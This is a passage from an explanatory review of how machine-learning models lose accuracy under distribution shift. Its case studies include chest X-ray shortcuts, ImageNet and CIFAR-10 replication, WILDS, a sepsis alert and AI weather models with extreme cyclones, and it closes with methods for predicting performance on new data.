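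In a milder and more realistic case, two hospitals with the same patients label 10% of their films differently. Any classifier is then wrong about each of those films at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some labelled target data.

A large λ also means that a model with a low error on P must have a high error on Q. Since λ is the lowest possible sum of the two errors, a model's error on Q is at least λ minus its error on P. If λ is 10%, a model with an error of 2% on P must have an error of at least 8% on Q. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) therefore concludes that a source-trained classifier can never be approximately correct on the target when the joint error is too large.

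Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their example of a spam filter, since users mostly agree on what spam is, but it is less safe in medicine.

Their full theorem also adds an allowance to the bound for estimating d from a limited sample. For linear rules with nine inputs, 100,000 unlabelled cases from each setting and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 20 percentage points. For a family of rules with a hundred times the VC dimension, the theorem's measure of complexity, it is almost 200 points, which makes the bound uninformative. The theorem helps explain what a transfer depends on, but it will not give a usable figure for a modern neural network.

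It did suggest training a network to represent the inputs so that source and target look alike. This reduces d but can raise λ. If one hospital's patients are mostly ill and the other's mostly healthy, a representation that removes the differences between the hospitals also removes much of the information about who is ill. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that the joint error was much higher on the features of a well-known alignment network than on those of an ordinary pretrained one.

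### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data for some incidental reason. A model that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut, as the alert model did with the lactate order.

Zech and colleagues found a very strong candidate for a shortcut in their X-rays, which contained signs of the hospital they came from. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right made this easy but weren't essential. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

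When pneumonia prevalence differs so much between hospitals, recognising the hospital greatly improves a model's score. The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In the combined data, 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH. Ranking films by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

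These results are consistent with the pneumonia model using a shortcut but do not prove that it did. A further experiment comes closer to proving it. The researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall prevalence of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
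|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the models did on films from the hospitals they were trained on. All four models with uneven training data did worse in Indiana than the model with balanced data, and the one that scored highest at the training hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the pattern is hard to explain unless the models were using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

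A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

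Early COVID-19 detectors were even more prone to learning shortcuts, because their developers often took all the positive films from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive films from scientific publications and websites, and negative films from the NIH's collection of about 112,000. They report that the model lost half of its predictive performance on films from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

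They then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. This raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative film by a factor of about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The result is direct evidence that the marker affected the model's answer, but the factor comes from a single pair of films and may not be typical.

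DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether concept shift could explain the loss. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. When the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the loss remained.

Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut, because some work there too. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative films in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. Zech and colleagues mention a more worrying case, in which a model meant to detect collapsed lungs could instead learn to detect the chest tubes used to treat them. It might pass tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

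Better data collection reduces the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists assembled, and none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. But the paper covers only those two kinds of shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues took the COVID-positive X-rays for a second, better-matched training set from BIMCV, one of the three medically curated datasets, and models trained on that set still did poorly on data from elsewhere.

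### Why a model takes the shortcut

A model may rely on a shortcut even when the proper signal is sufficient on its own. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows why, using the example of a classifier that separates cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape always identifies it correctly, whereas the background is sometimes misleading.

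In an example with invented numbers, shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the photographs. A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs "cow" if the total is positive. Training starts with both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to the average product of its feature and the correct answer, which counts as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. That average is 1 for shape and 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for background.

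After this first step, a cow on sand scores 1 × 1 − 1.8 × 2 = −2.6, so the classifier labels it a camel. It labels 95% of the training photographs correctly but gets every unusual one wrong. Further training would eventually correct this, but slowly, because few errors remain to change the weights.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a statistical skew. They also identify a geometric skew, which affects even the classifier that unlimited training would produce, so longer training does not always prevent the loss of accuracy. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they tested such a classifier on images where the spurious link was reversed. Its accuracy fell steadily as the link in the training data became stronger.

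### When training leaves the choice open

In Zech and colleagues' data, recognising the hospital raised the score on the training distribution, so selecting a model for that score favoured models that recognised the hospital. Two models trained in the same way should then share the fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Which one it produces depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, and the models may behave very differently when conditions change.

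An epidemic forecast is a simple example of why accuracy can fall when conditions change. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A β of 1.3 with a D of 1 and a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 both give 0.3, so both fit the early data perfectly. But the first pair predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%.

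To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. They also repeated only the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger pretrained network. They tested the resulting models on ordinary photographs, on digitally corrupted versions of the same photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

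| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 models have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. On pixelated photographs, the spread in accuracy is over twenty times as large, so two models can easily differ by five points. A developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the better models, because scores on it had no clear correlation with scores on the corrupted images.

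All 50 models lost roughly 50 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, and their final scores were within about a point of one another. ObjectNet covers fewer categories, so the comparison with the original test is approximate. Underspecification explains why models with equal test scores perform differently when conditions change, but it explains little of the average fall in this experiment. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only some of the models a procedure could produce, so better ones may exist that no run found.

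The same researchers also found this effect in ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again trained from different random starting points. The versions varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly accurate probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth.

Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The researchers then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment figures, and the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A buyer concerned about stereotyping would have learned almost nothing about it from the test score.

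### Do larger models have the same problems?

BiT lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50 on every altered set, so a larger model and more training data seem to reduce the average loss. But the differences between runs remained, and for contrast they were larger.

More recent evidence is limited. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious features in the data used to fine-tune Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one set of questions about documents, only the correct answers included an irrelevant date. They compared data in which 10% of the examples carried the planted pattern with data in which 90% did.

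Accuracy often fell as the share rose, but sometimes it stayed level or improved. One of the largest falls came from training data in which every preferred answer was "no answer". A model that learns to refuse from such data is arguably doing what its trainers rewarded, so this is weak evidence of a shortcut. Among training methods, those that learn from pairs of better and worse answers did best in arithmetic, while plain imitation of good answers did best on questions about documents. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

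Another reason for caution is that they evaluated only one trained model for each combination of three sizes, nine datasets, three methods and two shares of planted examples, 162 in total. Some of the differences could therefore be due to the random seed, the effect that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

Uneven performance persists in smaller models. Gourabathina and colleagues report that an ordinary network trained on intensive-care records was 80.0% accurate on average but 72.1% for the worst-served patient group, with groups defined by race and gender. Their correction raised the lower figure by 6.1 points without using group labels. They also prove that training to protect a list of known groups gives no guarantee for a group missing from the list and can leave that group worse off than ordinary training would.

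Repeating the full training of the largest language models dozens of times would cost too much. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT, costs less, but it cannot show how chance in the original training affected the model. A buyer normally gets one trained model and cannot see how others trained the same way would have behaved.

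## How much accuracy is lost on new data?

Published accuracy losses range from about 3 percentage points to more than 20, largely because researchers mean different things by "new". A test at a new hospital changes the patients, the scanners and the people who write the labels at once, so it measures the total loss but doesn't show which change caused it. Other tests change as little as possible, or remove only one part of the training data.

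### Building the same test twice

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of tiny images in ten categories. For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images from both, and often adjusted their models until the scores rose. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether classifiers would score as well on new test sets built using the original methods.

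The researchers took new ImageNet candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, and used only pictures uploaded in a similar period. Online workers then checked the labels, following the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which students had also done for the first version. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

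Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. To sort out the possible causes, let S be the old test set, drawn from distribution P, and S′ the new one, drawn from Q. If E is a model's error rate, its rise splits into three parts:

E(S′) − E(S) = [E(P) − E(S)] + [E(Q) − E(P)] + [E(S′) − E(Q)]

The adaptivity gap, E(P) − E(S), is how much repeated tuning on S has made the model look better than it is. The distribution gap, E(Q) − E(P), is the effect of any difference between the old and new populations of images. The generalisation gap, E(S′) − E(Q), is the random variation from sampling the new test images.

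ResNet-152, a widely used network, was correct on 78.3% of the old ImageNet test and 67.0% of the new one, so its error rate rose 11.3 points, from 21.7% to 33.0%. On 10,000 photographs, that is 3,300 errors instead of the 2,170 a user would expect from the old score. Chance explains little of this increase, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about two points, even at 99.99% confidence. The other two gaps account for the remaining nine points or more, but one model's results can't show how much each contributes, because nobody can observe E(P).

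Results from many models help. Later models had gone through more tuning on the same test images, so if tuning caused the fall, they should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Plotted against the old accuracies, the new ones lay close to a straight line on each dataset:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

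For ResNet-152, the first line gives 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause of the drop. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, because that would not change the slope.

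They also took the slopes to mean that more accurate models are more robust. Their own illustration of how a straight line could arise suggests a more mundane explanation. Each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is the area under a bell curve up to the skill minus the difficulty. Suppose the new images are harder by the same amount for every model, which lowers each model by 0.33 on the bell-curve scale.

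| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy if all images are equally harder | New accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early network | 56.5% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the most accurate on the old test | 82.9% | 73.2% | 72.2% |

The better models lose fewer points in the third column, although the shift puts all three models at an equal disadvantage. A smaller loss in points is therefore weak evidence that a model is more robust.

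### Were the new photographs simply harder?

The way ImageNet's makers used online workers to filter photographs turned out to matter a great deal. Workers saw a grid of photographs with a category name and selected those that matched. The share of workers who selected a photograph is its selection frequency. ImageNet's makers left out photographs with a low selection frequency because these tend to be confusing or wrongly labelled.

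Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from one pool of candidate images, using different rules for selection frequency. They also removed mislabelled images by hand. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original test images.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
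| Take only those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes average accuracy by about 14 points, enough to turn the loss into a small gain. The headline figure of 11 to 14 points comes from the first rule, which looks like the fairest of the three.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that it was not fair, because only about ten workers had judged each photograph and the frequencies were therefore noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of workers would select a clear photograph and 50% would select an unclear one. Suppose also that 90% of the photographs in the original test set are clear, since its makers had already filtered it, but only 30% of the new candidates are. Among photographs that exactly eight of ten workers selected,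 about 98% of the originals are clear but only about 75% of the candidates are, because the candidate pool contains so many unclear photographs that quite a few get eight votes by luck. The two groups have the same score, but if many more workers judged them, about 80% would select the originals and 72% the candidates.

To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images, which had previously scored two points higher, were 4.5 points lower. Both figures probably rose because these workers were better paid and had passed a quality screen. The bias also appears in the first team's data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy loss grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy measurements cause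 the bias.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the models would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. The average loss shrank from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. That estimate depends on a fitted model of the noise. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker frequencies instead leaves a loss of 5.7 points, or 4.6 after a standard correction for small samples. By all three methods, harder photographs account for at least half of the loss, so the objection is convincing even if 3.6 is not exact. They also suspect that some workers are more willing than others to select any picture, which would hide further bias and make the true remaining loss even smaller.

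The models still lose 11.7 points of accuracy on the new photographs, and a user with similar photographs would see those extra mistakes. The correction changes only the explanation for the loss. Accuracy on the new test also still rises in a straight line with accuracy on the original, but the slope falls to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models therefore no longer improve more on the new test than on the original. This weakens the evidence against overfitting from tuning, although there is still no clear sign that they improve less.

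The correction applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues had people classify the images that were hardest for the models, and people were about as accurate on the new images as on the original ones. This suggests that the loss of accuracy is specific to the models, though the evidence comes from a small side experiment.

### Holding back whole hospitals, cameras and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten datasets in which conditions deliberately differ between training and test data, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to keep them the same. Each case is tagged with its origin, such as a hospital or a camera, and training and test cases are usually split by these tags rather than at random.

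In Camelyon17, a network decides whether small patches of lymph-node tissue contain a tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and the test patches come from one that contributed nothing to the training set. In iWildCam, the network identifies 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training photographs. Its score is the F1 averaged over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. In FMoW, the network recognises 62 kinds of buildings and land use in satellite images. It trains on images from before 2013, and its score comes from images taken from 2016 onwards in the region of the world where it does worst.

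| Dataset | What is new in the test | In-distribution score | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | The hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | The cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | The years | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The network's margin over guessing fell from 43 percentage points to 20 on out-of-distribution data. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because out-of-distribution accuracy varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

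The in-distribution column also needs careful reading. For Camelyon17 and iWildCam, it comes from held-back cases at the training hospitals and cameras, so the comparison changes the cases themselves as well as the network's familiarity with them. Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with another of their datasets, in which a network learns to count heads of wheat in European fields and is tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads there are harder to separate, even for a network trained only on those fields. Some of the apparent loss would then not be due to distribution shift.

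To check whether new test cases are simply harder, WILDS keeps them fixed and changes the training data. For FMoW, a second network was trained on a mixture that included some recent images. Its worst-region accuracy on recent test images was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary network, so the ordinary network's low score can't be explained only by harder images. The simpler method, comparing one network's accuracy on familiar and new test cases, is probably good enough for iWildCam, because its 323 cameras were assigned at random. It is less reliable with five hospitals, since the one held back may happen to have difficult slides.

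Differences in performance can have causes other than distribution shift, as a dataset that Koh and colleagues left out of the benchmark shows. The task was to predict, from New York police records, whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance varied widely between racial groups and between parts of the city. Training models specifically for the groups and places with the worst results did not shrink the differences, so distribution shift was not the cause. The researchers think the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

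Shifts can also combine. In FMoW, the difference between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. A developer who compared regions on old images but checked only the average on new ones would have missed the regions where the network did worst.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to resist distribution shift. On Camelyon17 these scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, against 70.3% for ordinary training, which minimises average error. The only clear improvement was on a dataset of online comments, where the lowest accuracy for any demographic group rose from 56.0% to as much as 70.0%. These results date from 2021, and later methods may do better.

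The benchmark shows that losses of 15 to 20 points occur in realistic tasks, but not how common they are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large loss. They tried and rejected several others on which models lost little or no accuracy, including Yelp reviews from new users or later years and object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations.

### A sepsis alarm in use

Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores inpatients' risk of sepsis. Tests of this product measure how well it performs in hospitals, including the effects of any faults in the records and any mismatch with local practice.

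*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients. Every hospital therefore used the same formula, so results from different hospitals show how well it transferred. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The formula separated patients with and without sepsis well at the top of that range, but at the bottom it was slightly worse than guessing and tended to give patients with sepsis lower scores.

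Some of this spread may come from how researchers evaluate the model rather than from differences between hospitals. The model produces many scores during one stay, and researchers can judge it score by score or patient by patient. Suppose it scores a patient without sepsis every hour for three days, and each score independently has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. Judged score by score, the model is right 99% of the time for this patient, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the stay is 1 − 0.99^72, or about 52%. Real scores from one patient are not independent, so the true difference would be smaller, but two teams could still reach different verdicts on the same records. They could also disagree about which patients had sepsis, because doctors use more than one definition.

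Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees and is trained on the records of the hospital that will use it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest of these AUCs is about equal to the highest from external validations of the first version.

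However, local training means that each hospital tests a model on patients much like those it learned from, so the evaluation no longer measures how well a model transfers from one hospital to another. The improvement may come from the local data, the new type of model or the choice of hospitals, so it is not evidence that the new model transfers better. The study also reports high variability between institutions, which shows that local training did not make performance uniform.

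It also found that staff had to deal with a great many alerts, few of which were correct. Even a model with a high AUC can produce more false alarms than correct ones when an illness is rare, as in the imaginary rural hospital. The study advises each hospital to validate the model on its own patients. Many hospitals have apparently introduced such tools without doing so.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

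None of these comparisons fully controls the model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did so in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training the same weather model on deliberately incomplete histories. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and then uses its own prediction to go further. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, here for 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They compared versions trained on

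- the full history;
- a history without any moment at which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- a history of the same reduced size, with moments removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept;
- two histories that lack strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, which made 25 models. They tested the models on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

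The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without them failed badly. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's wind speed rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days. Based on these forecasts, the public would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one. Across all 20 cyclones, no forecast reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

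The randomly reduced history was a quarter shorter than the full one, yet the models trained on it did about as well. The failure therefore came from the missing storms, not from having less data.

Ordinary scores did not reveal this weakness, because the version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Cyclone paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

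Some knowledge carried over between oceans. The versions trained without strong cyclones in one basin forecast Category 5 storms there much better than the version trained without them anywhere, and the pressures they forecast often fell well below 970 hectopascals. In the Western Pacific, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on the full history for 3 of the 13 storms tested. It did worse on the other 10, perhaps because it had fewer intense storms to learn from overall.

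However, training on other storms helped this network only if those storms worked in the same physical way as the new ones, wherever they occurred. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones was still trained on many storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy from a different source, and their winds relate to pressure differently.

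Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of extreme weather, and they describe the extension to other models as speculation. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, supports part of that speculation. It examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain across the area in twelve hours. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

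The training data for GraphCast and AIFS contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Although the models at first appeared to have extrapolated from weaker storms, the researchers found no signs of this and some signs that the models had learned from the storms of equal or greater strength. This evidence is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment because retraining either model from scratch without those storms would have taken too much computing power. The researchers relied instead on partial retraining and on an analysis of which regions influence the forecast for Dubai.

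The cyclone experiment also does not imply that AI weather models are poor at forecasting strong cyclones in general. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model whose training data include a global database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three recent AI models on 178 cyclones and finds that the two in operational use beat a leading conventional forecast by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Both results are compatible with the experiment, since real training data contain strong cyclones. The risk is that AI models will forecast poorly when a storm is stronger than any comparable one on record.

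### Why there is no typical loss

Averaging these losses would be a mistake, because even their ranking depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. The table shows three of them both ways.

| Model and test | Old error rate | New error rate | Rise in points | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate CIFAR-10 model, rebuilt test | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
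| ResNet-152, rebuilt ImageNet test | 21.7% | 33.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 network, new hospital | 6.8% | 29.7% | 22.9 | 4.4 |

The CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, while ResNet-152's rose by half. This ratio matters to people who have to deal with each error. Choosing between a model and a human expert requires the new error rate itself, which is still lowest for the CIFAR-10 model of the three.

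The published figures are also unrepresentative. Koh and colleagues selected for large losses, and other researchers have less reason to write up a model that worked equally well elsewhere. Each loss is specific to the two distributions being compared. The same sepsis formula, for example, produced AUCs of 0.83 and 0.47.

In all of these results, the original test score did not indicate how large the loss would be, and performance held up better where training had included cases like the new ones. Including recent satellite images in the training data raised accuracy on other recent images, and training on strong cyclones in one ocean improved performance on those in another. But it is hard to judge in advance which similarities matter, as with the storms, where low pressure seemed to be the relevant similarity but was not.

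## Can performance under new conditions be predicted?

A single model's test score gives little indication of how much accuracy it will lose on other data, but the scores of many models together can be more informative. When Recht and colleagues plotted image classifiers' accuracy on the old test against their accuracy on the rebuilt one, the points lay close to a straight line. If a similar line holds for the data a developer cares about, the developer can predict a model's accuracy on that data from its old test score.

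### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how common such lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models of different types and sizes on different amounts of data. They measured each model's accuracy on held-back cases from the training distribution and on labelled cases from another distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

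They first converted every accuracy with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Lines fitted to plain percentages can lead to impossible predictions. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10, for instance, gives a negative new accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the old test. On the probit scale the line is

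Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used 50 networks to estimate a slope of a = 0.946 and an intercept of b = −0.309 for the rebuilt ImageNet test. ResNet-152's accuracy of 78.3% on the original test is 0.782 on the probit scale, so the line predicts 0.946 × 0.782 − 0.309 = 0.431, or an accuracy of 66.7%. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%.

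Miller and colleagues found many fits this close. R², the share of the variation a line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for 162 models on the later satellite images from WILDS. Stopping training early or using just 1% of the training data moved a model only along the line. Much older methods, such as classifying an image by its nearest neighbours, followed the same lines as neural networks.

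On a hopeful reading, better models are also more robust, so a developer can choose the one with the highest ordinary test score. Many researchers have also taken the lines' upward slope as evidence that models rarely raise their test scores by relying on spurious correlations in practice. If they did, the highest scorers should do worse on new data, and the lines would slope downwards.

Miller and colleagues were more cautious, because some shifts produced no line. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged at the new one from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Small details of a shift can also matter. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024)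 prove for a simple type of classifier that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the error on new data large, and report that this combination can even reverse the correlation.

Fitting the line also requires labelled cases from the new setting. For example, a hospital that has tested thirty models on labelled cases from its own patients can use those results to predict how the next model will perform on them.

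### Groups on which better models do worse

A line fitted to overall accuracy can also hide groups of cases that follow the opposite pattern. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for searching for such groups. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new cases each model classified correctly. OODSelect gives every case a weight between 0 and 1 and calculates each model's accuracy on the weighted cases. It then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between this accuracy and the ordinary test score as low as possible. A penalty keeps the selected subset close to a chosen size, and the researchers repeated the search for many sizes.

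The table shows the largest reported subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the ranking of the models, so a few extreme models have less influence on it.

| New data | Correlation, all cases | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, different groups mentioned | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
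| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera site | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

For the X-rays, a chart in the same paper gives a correlation of −0.60 instead of −0.46. Both values are negative, and the correlation for a subset of 50,000 was −0.83. On PACS, a set of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest such subset contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

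One objection is that a search through so many subsets will always find one on which the better model looks worse. Suppose model A is right on 90% of 1,000 images and model B on 80%, and their errors are independent. Then A alone is right on 180 images, B alone on 80, both on 720 and neither on 20. Removing the 180 images that only A gets right leaves 820, on which B scores 98% and A 88%. A now looks worse on 82% of the data, only because of how the images were chosen.

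If the errors are independent, however, the reversal disappears with new models, and another pair with the same overall accuracy would score about 90% and 80% on those 820 images. Salaudeen and colleagues tested for this by choosing the subsets with 60% of their models, tuning the search with another 20% and calculating the reported correlations from the remaining 20%. The negative correlations persisted, so luck with particular models cannot explain them.

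Because similar models might still share errors, the researchers also used some families of networks to choose X-ray subsets and then tested different families on them. The correlation became weaker but stayed negative. In random subsets of the same sizes, it mostly stayed positive, as in the full data.

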